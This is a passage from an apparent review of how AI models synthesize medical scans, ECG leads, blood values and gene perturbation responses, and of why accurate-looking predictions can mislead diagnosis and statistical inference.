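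These stains are also difficult to score because the reference often comes from a neighboring slice of tissue, so its cells do not line up exactly with those in the virtual image. *PGVMS* (2026) reports that blurring images raised their similarity scores even as fine detail disappeared. This is probably because a sharp cell in a slightly different position counts as two errors, one where the cell is and one where it should be, while a blurred cell produces only small differences at both points.

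### Amyloid scans predicted from MRI

Amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. New drugs target it, and patients have to show that they have a substantial amount before they can receive them. One way is a PET scan with a tracer that binds to amyloid. Doctors usually summarize the scan as a standardized uptake value ratio (SUVR):

SUVR = tracer uptake in the brain's cortex / tracer uptake in a reference region, such as the cerebellum

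The scan is positive if the SUVR is above a threshold that depends on the tracer and how the laboratory processes the images. MRI is cheaper and easier to get, but it shows brain shrinkage, which can begin years or decades after amyloid starts accumulating. Some people have a lot of amyloid but no visible shrinkage, and others have shrinkage from another cause.

Baron, Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *When Brains Disagree*, tested how much this limits synthesis, using 2,884 pairs of MRI and PET scans from 1,358 people. They trained the same synthesizer on three sets of patients. The first set included everyone, the second only "matching" patients (with both amyloid and shrinkage, or neither), and the third only "mismatched" patients (with one but not the other). They then classified the synthetic scans at the usual threshold and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the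 success rates for positive and negative patients. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Structural similarity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 0.905 | 57.4% |
| Matching patients | Matching patients | 0.901 | 82.3% |
| Matching patients | Mismatched patients | 0.904 | 19.0% |
| Mismatched patients | Mismatched patients | 0.912 | 83.2% |
| Mismatched patients | Matching patients | 0.893 | 15.3% |

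When trained on all patients, the synthesizer did little better than guessing, although its images closely resembled the real ones. The scores above 80% do not show that it could detect amyloid, because among matching patients shrinkage and amyloid go together by definition, and it only had to recognize shrinkage. Among mismatched patients the relationship is reversed, and a synthesizer that had learned the opposite rule was wrong more than 80% of the time, even though the structural similarity of its images hardly changed. A diffusion model showed the same pattern, which suggests that the limit comes from the data rather than the type of network.

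Earlier studies of amyloid synthesis reported anything from near-chance accuracy to over 80%, partly because a synthesizer looks more accurate on a research dataset with few mismatched patients. A doctor cannot know in advance whether a new patient is mismatched.

For patients with blood markers of Alzheimer's disease on record, Baron and colleagues gave the synthesizer these real measurements along with the MRI scan. Balanced accuracy on 199 test pairs rose from 64.5% to 85.3%, while structural similarity rose only from 0.907 to 0.910.

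Li, Deek and colleagues (2026), in *SUPRA*, found the same when they retrained four published synthesizers. They measured how often a randomly chosen positive patient received a higher SUVR than a randomly chosen negative one; chance alone would give 50%. The four synthesizers scored between 44% and 63% across two groups of patients. Their own model, SUPRA, first predicts the amyloid level in each part of the brain from blood markers, then maps these levels onto the patient's MRI scan and refines the result. It scored 91% in one group and 82% in the other. When they trained it without the blood markers, both figures dropped to 62%, but the images looked almost as good.

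One of those markers, p-tau217, scored 89% and 80% on its own, so turning the blood test into a brain scan added very little to deciding whether a patient has amyloid. The synthetic scan did provide regional estimates, which a single blood value cannot provide. In the first group, its estimates for the striatum, a deep region, correlated better with the real scan than the blood value did (0.56 against 0.42). But in the second group, the blood value correlated better across the main cortical region (0.64 against 0.59).

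Three of the four published synthesizers gave nearly everyone a similar SUVR. This shrinkage toward the average is expected when a source contains little information about the target. As a result, their classifications depended mostly on whether that value fell above or below the treatment threshold. In the first group, one of the three identified only 2% of the positive patients. In the second group, all four synthesizers classified almost everyone as positive.

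SUPRA's values varied more but also tended toward the average. In the second group, at the threshold for real scans, it correctly identified 95% of positive patients but only 49% of negative ones. About half of the people without significant amyloid would have appeared eligible for a drug that could not help them. Raising the threshold from 1.32 to 1.41 lowered the first figure to 75% and raised the second to 71%. Choosing the new threshold required real PET scans from similar patients, so a clinic without PET could not choose one by itself.

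Individual values are also imprecise. In the first group, where the threshold was 1.29, SUPRA's average error was close to zero, and about 95% of its errors were within 0.36 of that average. If a synthetic scan gives an SUVR of 1.35, which counts as positive, the real value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.7, so the patient may actually be below the threshold.

Doctors may use amyloid PET to check an uncertain blood test, but a synthetic scan that relies on the same blood test cannot provide that check. If the blood test is wrong, the synthetic scan will probably be wrong in the same direction, and the two will appear to confirm each other. Software that uses MRI to sharpen a real PET scan does not have this particular problem, because the patient has received the tracer.

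### A prostate scan from age and a blood test

A synthesizer can produce a detailed scan even when its inputs contain no information about where a disease is. Maglalang Israel, Gedde and Fernandez-Quilez (2026), in *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading?*, trained a diffusion model to generate prostate MRI scans from the patient's age and his level of PSA, a blood protein that tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer. Both help estimate his risk but cannot show the shape of his prostate or the position of a tumor.

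For each of 50 patients, a radiologist compared a "personalized" scan with one that the model had generated without any patient information. The radiologist knew the patient's age and PSA but not how the researchers had made the images. The personalized scan seemed more clinically plausible to the radiologist in 76% of cases, and the median plausibility score was 5 out of 7 for personalized scans, against 3 for the others. The radiologist was also slightly more confident in interpreting the personalized scans, with a score of 4 against 3.

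Personalization made the scans more realistic as a collection, but by the usual metrics the personalized scans were no closer to each patient's real anatomy than the generic ones. Their structural similarity to the same patient's real scan averaged 0.11, the same score the generic scans got when the researchers compared each of them with every patient's real scans.

In 36% of cases, the radiologist rated the personalized scan as more likely to mislead. Some of these scans contained small, distinct spots that looked like findings, although age and PSA could not have revealed them. Doctors use prostate MRI to decide where to take tissue samples, so they might aim a needle at an invented spot and miss a real tumor elsewhere. The scan may also seem to confirm a suspicion raised by a high PSA, even though the PSA was used to generate the scan.

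Maglalang Israel and colleagues present this as a pilot study. It relied on one radiologist with a little over two years of experience in prostate MRI, and it measured the perceived risk of a misleading image rather than actual mistakes. The percentages could easily differ with other readers. But no reader could recover a tumor's position from these scans, because the model's input did not include it.

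## Heart traces, blood tests and laboratory experiments predicted by models

A man's age and PSA level contain no information about where a tumor lies, whereas some parts of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the recording of the heart's electrical activity from the skin, can be calculated exactly from other parts. A blood result can be predicted much less exactly from an ECG or a medical record. A cell's response to an untried experiment can depend on biology that the model's input hardly reflects.

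### How a few leads can determine the rest

A standard ECG has 12 leads, each a recording over time of the voltage between two places on the body. Six limb leads come from electrodes on the arms and legs, and six chest leads, V1 to V6, come from electrodes placed from the breastbone around to the left side. A smartwatch usually records only lead I, the voltage between the two arms, and hospital monitors often show only lead II, between the right arm and the left leg. Doctors' criteria and most ECG software are designed for all 12, so developers build synthesizers to fill in the missing leads.

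Four of the limb leads can be calculated from leads I and II without a synthesizer, because all six come from the same three electrodes. Lead III is II − I, aVF is II − I/2, aVL is I − II/2, and aVR is −(I + II)/2. If lead I is 0.5 millivolts at some instant and lead II is 0.8, aVF is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 millivolts in every patient.

The chest leads require an approximation. From a distance, the currents in the heart muscle at any instant act roughly like one small battery with a strength and a direction. Three numbers describe this battery: its components from right to left (x), from head to foot (y) and from front to back (z). *A lightweight piecewise linear synthesis method for standard 12-lead ECG signals* treats the heart and torso as a linear system, in which the skin voltages follow the heart's currents in proportion and without delay. Each lead is then a weighted sum:

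V(t) = a × x(t) + b × y(t) + c × z(t)

The weights a, b and c depend on where the electrodes sit and how the body conducts electricity. If the weights are known, three leads pointing in different directions give three equations that can be solved for x, y and z, and every other lead can be calculated from those values. The Dower transform, a much older method than neural networks, does this from three leads at roughly right angles. The handheld recorder of the US company HeartBeam, which has been through regulatory review, uses the same principle.

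Leads I and II lie in a plane parallel to the front of the chest, so they do not directly record the front-to-back component of the heart's electrical activity. Adding a chest lead should therefore help considerably, and Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi (2026) found in *BiMa-ECGSR* that it did. They trained a network on 17,417 recordings from a German collection and tested it on 2,198 others. They also gave the rebuilt ECGs to a classifier trained only on real ones. The last two columns show how often the classifier ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, where guessing would score 0.5.

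| Measured leads | Correlation of predicted and real chest leads | Same, for a simple linear filter | Classifier score, mostly rhythm and conduction problems | Classifier score, heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.919 | 0.783 | 0.920 | 0.770 |
| II | 0.917 | 0.785 | 0.921 | 0.823 |
| I, II and V1 | 0.964 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.914 |
| All 12 (real ECG) | – | – | 0.945 | 0.924 |

Reconstructed heart traces preserve signs of rhythm problems well because these problems mainly affect the timing of the heartbeat, which every lead records. When traces were reconstructed from lead II alone, the score for rhythm problems fell by only 0.024. It fell by about 0.04 on recordings from the United States and China.

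A heart attack can change the ECG in some directions and not in others. The score for detecting one dropped by 0.10 when the ECG was synthesized from lead II and by 0.15 when it was synthesized from lead I. The correlations for the two leads are almost equal, so they don't reflect this difference. Adding one measured chest lead removed most of the loss.

A single lead supplies only one number per instant, too few to solve for x, y and z. The network does better than this suggests because it uses five seconds of signal at once and has learned how a heartbeat usually unfolds. From lead I it predicted aVF, which points at a right angle to lead I, with a correlation of 0.713, compared with 0.390 for the linear filter. But a heart attack may alter the usual course of a heartbeat, so what the network learned helps least during a heart attack, when a doctor most needs the missing lead.

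Lomoio and colleagues also trained a diffusion model to predict the missing leads from lead II. Samples drawn in six steps had a correlation of 0.862 across all the missing leads, compared with 0.914 for the ordinary network. As with MRI and CT, random sampling made the individual result less accurate.

### Local damage, body shape and electrode position

The battery approximation is least accurate close to the heart. Chest electrodes sit a few centimeters from the muscle, and ischemia, a shortage of blood supply, may affect only a small patch of it. That patch can shift the voltage at the nearest electrode while barely changing the others. Three numbers then no longer describe the heart's activity, and a reconstruction from distant leads will tend to show the ordinary trace.

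Even under the approximation, a single lead can miss a heart attack completely. Suppose ischemia in the bottom wall of the heart adds 0.2 millivolts in the head-to-foot direction. Lead II, at 60 degrees to the horizontal, changes by about 0.17 millivolts, but lead I is horizontal and does not change. A reconstruction from lead I therefore cannot show the ischemia. The review *Wearable Electrocardiogram Technologies for the Early Detection of Acute Coronary Syndromes* calls devices that record only lead I effectively "blind" to acute ischemia in the regions supplied by two of the heart's main arteries. It considers lead synthesis a promising remedy when the inputs are several leads that cover different directions.

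*AI-enhanced reconstruction of the 12-lead electrocardiogram via 3-leads with accurate clinical assessment* had cardiologists, rather than a classifier, look for signs of STEMI, a type of heart attack in which an artery is usually fully blocked and doctors need to reopen it quickly.

| ECG | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 leads | 84.6% | 68.7% | 100% |
| Rebuilt from I, II and V3 | 81.4% | 62.4% | 100% |
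| Rebuilt from I and II | 75.5% | 51.3% | 100% |

Of every 100 ECGs with signs of STEMI, the cardiologists would miss 31 on the originals, 38 on reconstructions from three leads and 49 on reconstructions from two. The margins of error on the sensitivities are about nine percentage points, so chance may explain the small loss with three leads but is less likely to explain the loss with two. The reconstructions did not lead anyone to report a heart attack that wasn't there, which is reassuring about hallucinations, but a missed STEMI is the more dangerous mistake.

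The weights in the equation also differ between people, because the position of the heart, the lungs and the layers of fat and muscle affect how the heart's currents reach the skin. Lomoio and colleagues report that, in earlier methods, weights averaged over a population became less accurate as more chest leads were missing. Weights fitted to one person avoid this, but that person first needs a full 12-lead ECG, and the fitted weights become wrong if the electrodes are later placed slightly differently.

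Their own experiment did not include this source of error. They took the input leads from complete hospital recordings, with the electrodes in standard positions, whereas a watch or a patch makes contact in different places and picks up more noise. They also rescaled every lead to the same spread, so they could not test signs that depend on absolute voltage, such as those of a thickened heart wall. Their results for three leads are therefore strong evidence that the missing information can be recovered under good conditions, but weaker evidence of how well a device would work at home.

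Synthesis is easier when a hospital already has a standard 12-lead ECG and wants leads from the back and right side of the chest. The 12 leads contain eight independent signals, so much less has to be estimated. Placing electrodes on the back requires the patient to lie on one side, which is awkward in an emergency. *Clinical Utility of Synthesized 18-Lead Electrocardiography* (Yamamoto, Awano and colleagues, 2024) reviews software that computes six of these extra leads from the standard 12 and reports good agreement with real recordings.

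### Potassium predicted from a heartbeat

An ECG also reflects the blood's chemistry. Potassium helps set the voltage across heart muscle cells, and too much of it can cause a fatal rhythm. The normal range in blood is roughly 3.5 to 5 millimoles per liter (mmol/L). *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms* describes the signs of high potassium, which usually appear above about 6 mmol/L. The T wave (the bump at the end of each beat) becomes taller, and the main spike becomes wider.

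Potassium changes the T wave, but so do heart disease, drugs and ordinary differences between people, so one ECG is compatible with a range of potassium levels. *Quantification and classification of potassium and calcium disorders with the electrocardiogram* collects results from several groups, including a method with a single formula for everyone that had a mean absolute error of 0.50 mmol/L. Potassium in those patients had a standard deviation of about 0.8 mmol/L, so always guessing their average would have given an error of about 0.64 if the values were normally distributed. The method reduced that error by only about a fifth. Fitting the formula to each patient separately reduced the error to 0.36, but this requires real blood tests from the same person.

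Classifying potassium as high or low is easier than estimating the exact level. *A Deep-Learning Algorithm (ECG12Net) for Detecting Hypokalemia and Hyperkalemia by Electrocardiography* describes a network trained on 66,321 ECGs with matching blood results. On 300 ECGs, the network outperformed three emergency physicians and three cardiologists. It detected 83.3% of cases of high potassium and correctly ruled out the condition in 97.8% of the other cases.

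The network's alarms would be less reliable in a population where high potassium is uncommon. If 1 patient in 100 has it, then among 10,000 patients the network would find 83 of the 100 cases and raise 218 false alarms, so about 28% of its alarms would be true. That is good enough for deciding who should have an urgent blood test, particularly since the ECG is available before the laboratory result, but it is a poor basis for treating someone without that test.

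### Tests that are missing for a reason

ECG12Net was trained only on data from patients who had come to an emergency department and had a potassium test. Doctors order this test when a patient has kidney failure, takes certain drugs or looks unwell, so patients with a result differ from those without one.

As before, x is the source, here the ECG or record, and y is the target, the blood result. A model trained on past results learns the average y among tested patients with a given x. For a new, untested patient, a doctor needs the average among untested patients with the same x. The two averages are equal only if, among patients with the same x, the decision to test did not depend on y. Statisticians call results "missing at random" if, given the recorded data, the chance of a missing test does not depend on the unknown value, and "missing not at random" if it still does.

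The difference matters most near a treatment threshold. Take a threshold of 5.5 mmol/L, a cutoff for high potassium in work described by *SHAP-Based Feature Augmentation and Stacking Ensemble Learning*. Suppose the following numbers, chosen for illustration:

1. Tested patients have an average potassium of 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9. Untested patients average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4.
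2. The shape of the ECG alone gives a rough, unbiased reading of potassium, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.9 in both groups.
3. For a certain ECG, this reading is 6.6. The best estimate moves from the group's average toward the reading, by the share 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.5 for tested patients. The model therefore outputs 4.8 + 0.5 × (6.6 − 4.8) = 5.7.
4. For tested patients, this estimate has a mean absolute error of about 0.5, similar to published methods. With an output of 5.7, the true value exceeds 5.5 in 62% of them.
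5. For untested patients, the right share is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.9²) = 0.165, and the best estimate is 4.2 + 0.165 × (6.6 − 4.2) = 4.6. The true value exceeds 5.5 in fewer than 1% of them.

The two groups have identical ECGs and model outputs, but the output is 1.1 too high for the untested group. If a doctor gave the untested patients a drug to lower potassium, almost none of them would need it, and the drug could push a normal level too low, which also disturbs the heart's rhythm. The developers would not see this error in their own test data, because everyone in it had a blood test result.

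Developers can correct part of the error by giving the model the reasons for testing, such as a diagnosis of kidney failure or a list of the patient's drugs. But doctors also decide whether to test based on things nobody writes down, such as how weak or confused a patient seems. Existing data can't show how much these matter, because the results needed to find out are missing. To get them, a hospital would have to test a random sample of patients whom doctors would otherwise have left untested.

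Software that fills gaps in medical records can estimate some missing values more reliably than others. Hematocrit, the percentage of blood volume taken up by red cells, is normally about three times the hemoglobin level in grams per deciliter, so either value is a fair guide to the other. Doctors test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, when they suspect a heart attack. Its level is harder to estimate because routine blood tests give little indication of it.

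If software fills in missing troponin results using data from patients who had the test, untested patients will usually look sicker than they are. But if results are missing because patients died or went straight to surgery before anyone took blood, the filled-in values will make them look too healthy. The direction of the error depends on why the tests are missing, so a single correction won't work for a whole record. A plausible filled-in value can also discourage a doctor from ordering the real test, because the record no longer looks incomplete.

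### Protein structures

Biologists also use predictions in place of experiments they have not done, most successfully for protein structure. The order of a protein's amino acids, its building blocks, largely determines how it folds, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold model predicts the folded shape from that order. It learned from structures that laboratories had already determined and from the sequences of related proteins.

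Laboratories usually determine a protein's structure by X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein and record how it scatters X-rays. Software turns the data into a density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are, and a biologist or program fits atoms into it. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with such maps. This is a stricter test than comparing them with published structures, which already contain someone's interpretation of a map.

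Many of AlphaFold's predictions matched the maps very closely, but others did not, including some parts that AlphaFold had rated as highly reliable. Some predicted proteins were distorted as a whole or had two large sections at the wrong angle to each other. Others had local errors in the path of the chain or the position of a side group.

One reason is that the sequence does not contain everything that affects the shape. A protein may bend around a drug molecule, a metal ion or another protein, none of which the original AlphaFold took as input. A prediction can therefore be realistic and still differ from the shape in the crystal. A small difference hardly matters for deciding which family a protein belongs to, but a side group in the wrong position can make a pocket look too small for a drug that would fit.

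Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold predictions speed up experiments but do not replace them. The detectors in crystallography record the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, the position of its waves relative to those of the other rays, and software needs both to compute a map. One solution is to calculate approximate phases from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold predictions have supplied this structure even where every candidate from the database of known structures had failed. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a program that works in cycles, each time using a prediction to compute a map, rebuilding the structure to fit the map, and making a new prediction with the help of the rebuilt structure.

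When crystallographers take phases from a predicted structure, the real X-ray measurements can correct a bad prediction, but not perfectly. Phases from a wrong structure pull the electron density map toward that structure, so the map may seem to confirm it. Crystallographers keep some of the X-ray data out of the fitting and check the finished structure against it.

### Gene experiments and simple baselines

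A cell's response to a change in one gene is far harder to predict than the shape of a protein. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, a laboratory uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn one gene down or up in many cells, then measures the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and their effects depend on the type of cell, so nobody can test every combination.

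*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep models with deliberately simple methods. Five were foundation models, which had first learned general patterns from large collections of cells. In one test, the models trained on 100 single-gene experiments and 62 experiments in which a pair of genes was made more active, then predicted the results for 62 other pairs.

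The crude method added up the single effects. With gene activity on a logarithmic scale:

predicted activity for A and B together = activity with A alone + activity with B alone − activity in untreated cells

If A raises a third gene by 1.0 and B raises it by 0.5, this method adds the two effects and predicts a rise of 1.5. All the deep models had substantially larger errors than this method.

Biologists often study pairs of genetic changes to find interactions, where the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Adding the separate effects therefore cannot predict an interaction. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones, and no deep model was better at identifying them than a method that always predicts no change.

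Some of the models' strongest predicted interactions were artifacts. The same two hemoglobin genes kept appearing near the top of the lists because most of the models predicted almost no change in their expression, although the single-gene experiments had changed it strongly. This mismatch looked like a surprising interaction, and a biologist who mistook the predictions for experimental results might have spent months studying it.

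In a second test, the models had to predict the effect of genes that they had never seen perturbed. The main baseline was again simple:

Y ≈ G × W × Pᵀ + b

Y is a table of gene activity after each perturbation. G describes each measured gene with 10 numbers, P does the same for each perturbed gene, W is a small fitted table that links them, and b is the average over all the training experiments. No deep model consistently beat this equation, or even b alone. The best results came from the same equation with P taken from real perturbation experiments in another type of cell. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but they invited the models' developers to check their code.

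The average does well because cells respond to many different perturbations in much the same way, for example by growing more slowly. Suppose this shared response accounts for 80% of the variation between genes in a typical experiment. A program that always outputs the shared response will have a correlation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with the real results without using any information about the perturbed gene. The brain anatomy in an fMRI volume inflates similarity scores for the same reason. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten datasets.

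### What changed in 2026

Researchers have tried to separate the shared response from the effect of the particular gene with new benchmarks. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) score every prediction in *AmbiModBench* against the average of the training experiments. They tested whether methods could predict the direction of change in the 100 genes that responded most strongly. In one cell type, a fairly simple statistical method beat the average by 2.31 percentage points, or about two genes in 100. It had no advantage in another cell type, and the result was inconclusive in a third dataset. They also showed that two widely used scores stay exactly the same if someone shuffles the gene labels, so a model could do well on them while predicting changes in the wrong genes.

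The choice of metric can also favor deep models. *VCBench* (2026) finds that linear methods capture the overall trend but make substantial errors about which genes change, and it cites metrics for perturbation-specific effects on which deep learning does better. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes whether deep models outperform linear methods as unresolved.

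In the 2025 round of the nonprofit Arc Institute's annual public competition, teams predicted the effects of turning down genes in human embryonic stem cells after seeing results from other experiments in the same cells. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, and that one of the other scores rose when a team simply made its predicted changes larger.

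The 2026 task was harder and closer to practical use. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams received only untreated cells from each new cell line and a list of genes. *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, reports that the leading teams started from real experiments on the same genes in other cells and adjusted the results to fit the new cells. They could do this because earlier public experiments had covered nearly all of the 300 test genes. Illumina, a sequencing company with a very large private collection of such experiments, won clearly, but two independent researchers came second using public data.

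Even the best predictions for one type of cell carried over too much from other types. When the same gene was turned down in two types of cell, the real responses had a similarity of only 0.55, but the ten leading models in the validation round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many effects. A typical experiment significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but the winning model typically predicted about 500. Even if 44 genes really changed, fewer than 9% of those 500 could be right.

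A stronger result for deep learning followed on December 1 in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model trained on 564 million cell profiles. The model predicts only how each response deviates from the average, so it cannot score well by reproducing what the responses share. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, a measure that accounts for disagreement between repeated experiments. The average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of comparable scope recovered 31%. Deep models can now beat the baseline that outperformed them in 2025, but about half of the achievable signal is still missing.

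### Choosing an experiment or replacing it

Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to choose experiments. They wanted to make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that certain engineered immune cells target. They ran virtual screens of every gene and 15,000 compounds, then tested selected candidates on real cells. Some compounds raised GPNMB levels and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines.

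A model can be useful for choosing which compounds to test even if most of its predictions are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 compounds have the desired effect and a laboratory can test 200. Testing 200 at random would find about two that work. If 10% of the model's top 200 work, the laboratory finds 20 and loses only some time and material on the other 180. A company that treated the 200 predictions as results would have 180 false positives and could not tell which 20 predictions were correct.

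Laboratory tests of only the top-ranked candidates reveal false positives, but not the working compounds that the model missed. In this example, the other 80 working compounds go untested because the model ranked them too low. Models whose predictions lean toward the shared response will tend to miss compounds with unusual effects, which may be the most interesting. A laboratory can estimate how much the model misses by reserving some of its 200 tests for compounds chosen at random.

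The prediction is least suitable as a replacement for an experiment when the question is how cell types differ. A neuroscientist may want to know whether turning down a gene affects neurons the way it affects blood cancer cells. If the model has mostly transferred the response from the cancer cells, it will predict a similar response in neurons, and she could publish that similarity as a finding about neurons. A single experiment in real neurons could show that the similarity came from the model.

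## What goes wrong when synthesized values are analysed as data

Researchers also combine synthesized values from many people to estimate an average, compare two groups or fit a line. Overestimates for some people and underestimates for others cancel out, but errors that all the outputs share remain. When the outputs share an error, a larger study only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) lists fifty examples of research, from genetics to economics, in which predictions can later be analysed as if they were observations. It shows that accurate predictions for individuals do not guarantee correct conclusions about a population.

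### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

Researchers usually report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if they repeated the study many times. For the average of n independent measurements with standard deviation s:

interval = average ± 1.96 × s / √n

Suppose a laboratory measures a blood protein in 100 patients and finds a standard deviation of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is the sample average ± 1.96. A synthesizer then predicts the protein level for 10,000 other patients. If a researcher treats these predictions as measurements, the same calculation gives ± 0.2 at most, but this reflects only the uncertainty in the synthesizer's average prediction, since none of these patients' levels were measured. If the predictions are 1 unit too high on average, averaging 10,000 of them does not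 remove the error, and the interval will almost certainly miss the patients' true average.

The predictions also vary less than real values, so s is too small. If they are conditional means that have a correlation of 0.7 with the real values, their standard deviation is 7 instead of 10, and the interval shrinks further, to ± 0.14.

Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020), in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*, demonstrated the problem on simulated data, where they could compare predicted outcomes with real ones. They estimated the slope relating an outcome to one variable. With the real outcomes, the slope was 3.87 and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, was 0.14. With predicted outcomes, the slope was 3.7 and the standard error was 0.068. The 95% confidence interval from the predicted outcomes, about 3.57 to 3.83, is about half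 as wide as the interval from the real outcomes and does not contain the real-data estimate.

### Differences that shrink

Because a conditional mean pulls unusual values toward the average, it also tends to shrink differences between groups. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, work out the consequence for a randomized trial. Suppose predictions follow real values according to:

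prediction = k × real value + c + random error

If the average prediction equals c + k × the real average, where c is a constant and k is between 0 and 1, a treatment that raises the real average by 10 raises the average prediction by only 10 × k. For an ideal conditional mean, k is the square of the correlation between predicted and real values. A correlation of 0.7 therefore shrinks an effect of 10 to 4.9, and 0.42 shrinks it to 1.8.

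Researchers can see this shrinkage only by grouping patients by their real values and averaging the predictions in each group. A common check, which groups patients by predicted value instead, does not reveal it. Among patients with a predicted value of 60, the real values may well average 60, so the synthesizer looks well calibrated.

Analyses of synthesized values can give nearly correct estimates. Salerno and colleagues simulated an outcome that was the sum of ten independent variables plus noise, then estimated how it depended on the first variable. When the prediction model used all ten variables as inputs, the estimated slope was close to the truth, although the predictions scattered too little around the line. The size of the bias therefore depends on how much information the model's inputs contain about the variable under study, as well as on the model's overall accuracy.

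Errors can also differ between the groups that researchers want to compare. Body mass index (weight divided by height squared) is a simple prediction of body fat that does not distinguish fat from muscle. Salerno and colleagues used data from a US national health survey to compare it with an X-ray method that measures fat directly. Some of their estimates of how obesity varied with age, sex and race changed in size or direction depending on the measure. Errors that differ systematically between men and women remain in any comparison of the two, so the argument sometimes made for using body mass index in population research, that its errors average out, does not apply to such comparisons.

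### Effects that vanish

A synthesizer can miss an effect entirely if a treatment changes the target but not the source. Suppose a new drug clears amyloid from the brain, lowering the average SUVR by 0.3 within six months, but changes nothing that an MRI scan shows. A company tests it in a randomized trial and, to save money, computes the amyloid scans from MRI. The drug and placebo groups will have about the same average synthetic SUVR, so the estimated effect will be near zero.

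Enrolling more patients makes this worse. If the synthetic values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's effect is about ±0.06 with 100 patients per group and ±0.006 with 10,000. The larger trial would seem to prove that an effective drug does nothing. If the drug also shrank the brain slightly, the synthetic scans might even show an increase in amyloid.

High accuracy in untreated patients does not guarantee correct estimates when a model's synthesized values are analysed as data. In Salerno and colleagues' simulation with ten variables, nine of the variables account for 9/11, or 82%, of the variance in the outcome. Predictions from a model that used only those nine gave a slope of about zero for the remaining variable, whose true slope was 1.

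Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) separated accuracy from bias even more clearly in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*. They simulated patients whose outcome depended equally on two hidden traits, and a treatment that changed only one of them. A model predicted the outcome from measurements of both traits, which were exact in some tests and noisy in others. The true effect of the treatment works out to about 0.66.

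| Correlation of measurement with the trait that the treatment changes | Correlation of measurement with the other trait | Share of outcome variance explained | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 51.4% | −0.53 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 51.5% | −0.01 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 80.7% | −0.22 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 80.7% | −0.01 |

Models that predicted outcomes in untreated patients equally well could therefore recover almost the whole effect or miss most of it. A developer who knew only that accuracy could not have told which models would recover the effect.

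### Predictions as surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers faced this problem long before they had synthesizers. Trials often use a surrogate outcome, which is quicker or cheaper to obtain than the outcome that matters to patients. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) connects AI predictions with this practice and gives the example of blood enzyme levels as a surrogate for heart muscle damage. Surrogates have failed badly. Dean and colleagues cite flecainide and encainide, two drugs that reduced minor heart rhythm disturbances but increased deaths.

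Dean and colleagues studied a design in which an AI model predicts a patient's long-term risk from an ECG taken before treatment and another taken afterward. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated treatment effect. For this to work, the treatment's action on the disease must show up in the ECG, and the link between ECG and disease that the model learned from untreated patients must still hold after treatment. Researchers cannot test these conditions without real outcomes from treated patients, so they have to argue for them from what they know about the treatment.

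Researchers tried the design on two breast cancer treatments that raise the risk of heart failure. Anthracyclines cause largely irreversible structural damage to the heart, while trastuzumab blocks signaling pathways and its effect is thought to be reversible. The uncorrected predictions recovered the effect of anthracyclines better than that of trastuzumab. This fits the idea that some mechanisms are more visible in an ECG than others, although only 195 patients received trastuzumab, compared with 644 who received anthracyclines. When the researchers corrected the predictions using real outcomes from half the patients, the results for both treatments were consistent with a conventional analysis. That analysis is an imperfect standard because the patients it compared were not randomly assigned to their therapies.

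The condition is much easier to meet when software only automates the reading of a real test. Dean and colleagues give the example of AIM-MASH, an AI tool the FDA has approved for scoring liver biopsies in trials. If a drug changes the liver, the change is in the tissue that the software examines.

### Correcting the estimate with real tests

Wang and colleagues proposed an early repair, which they called post-prediction inference. It has three steps:

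1. Researchers train a prediction model on one group of people.
2. In a second group, who have both real and predicted outcomes, they fit a simple model of how the two are related.
3. In the new study, which has only predictions, they use this simple model to simulate plausible real outcomes, including their scatter, and repeat the analysis many times.

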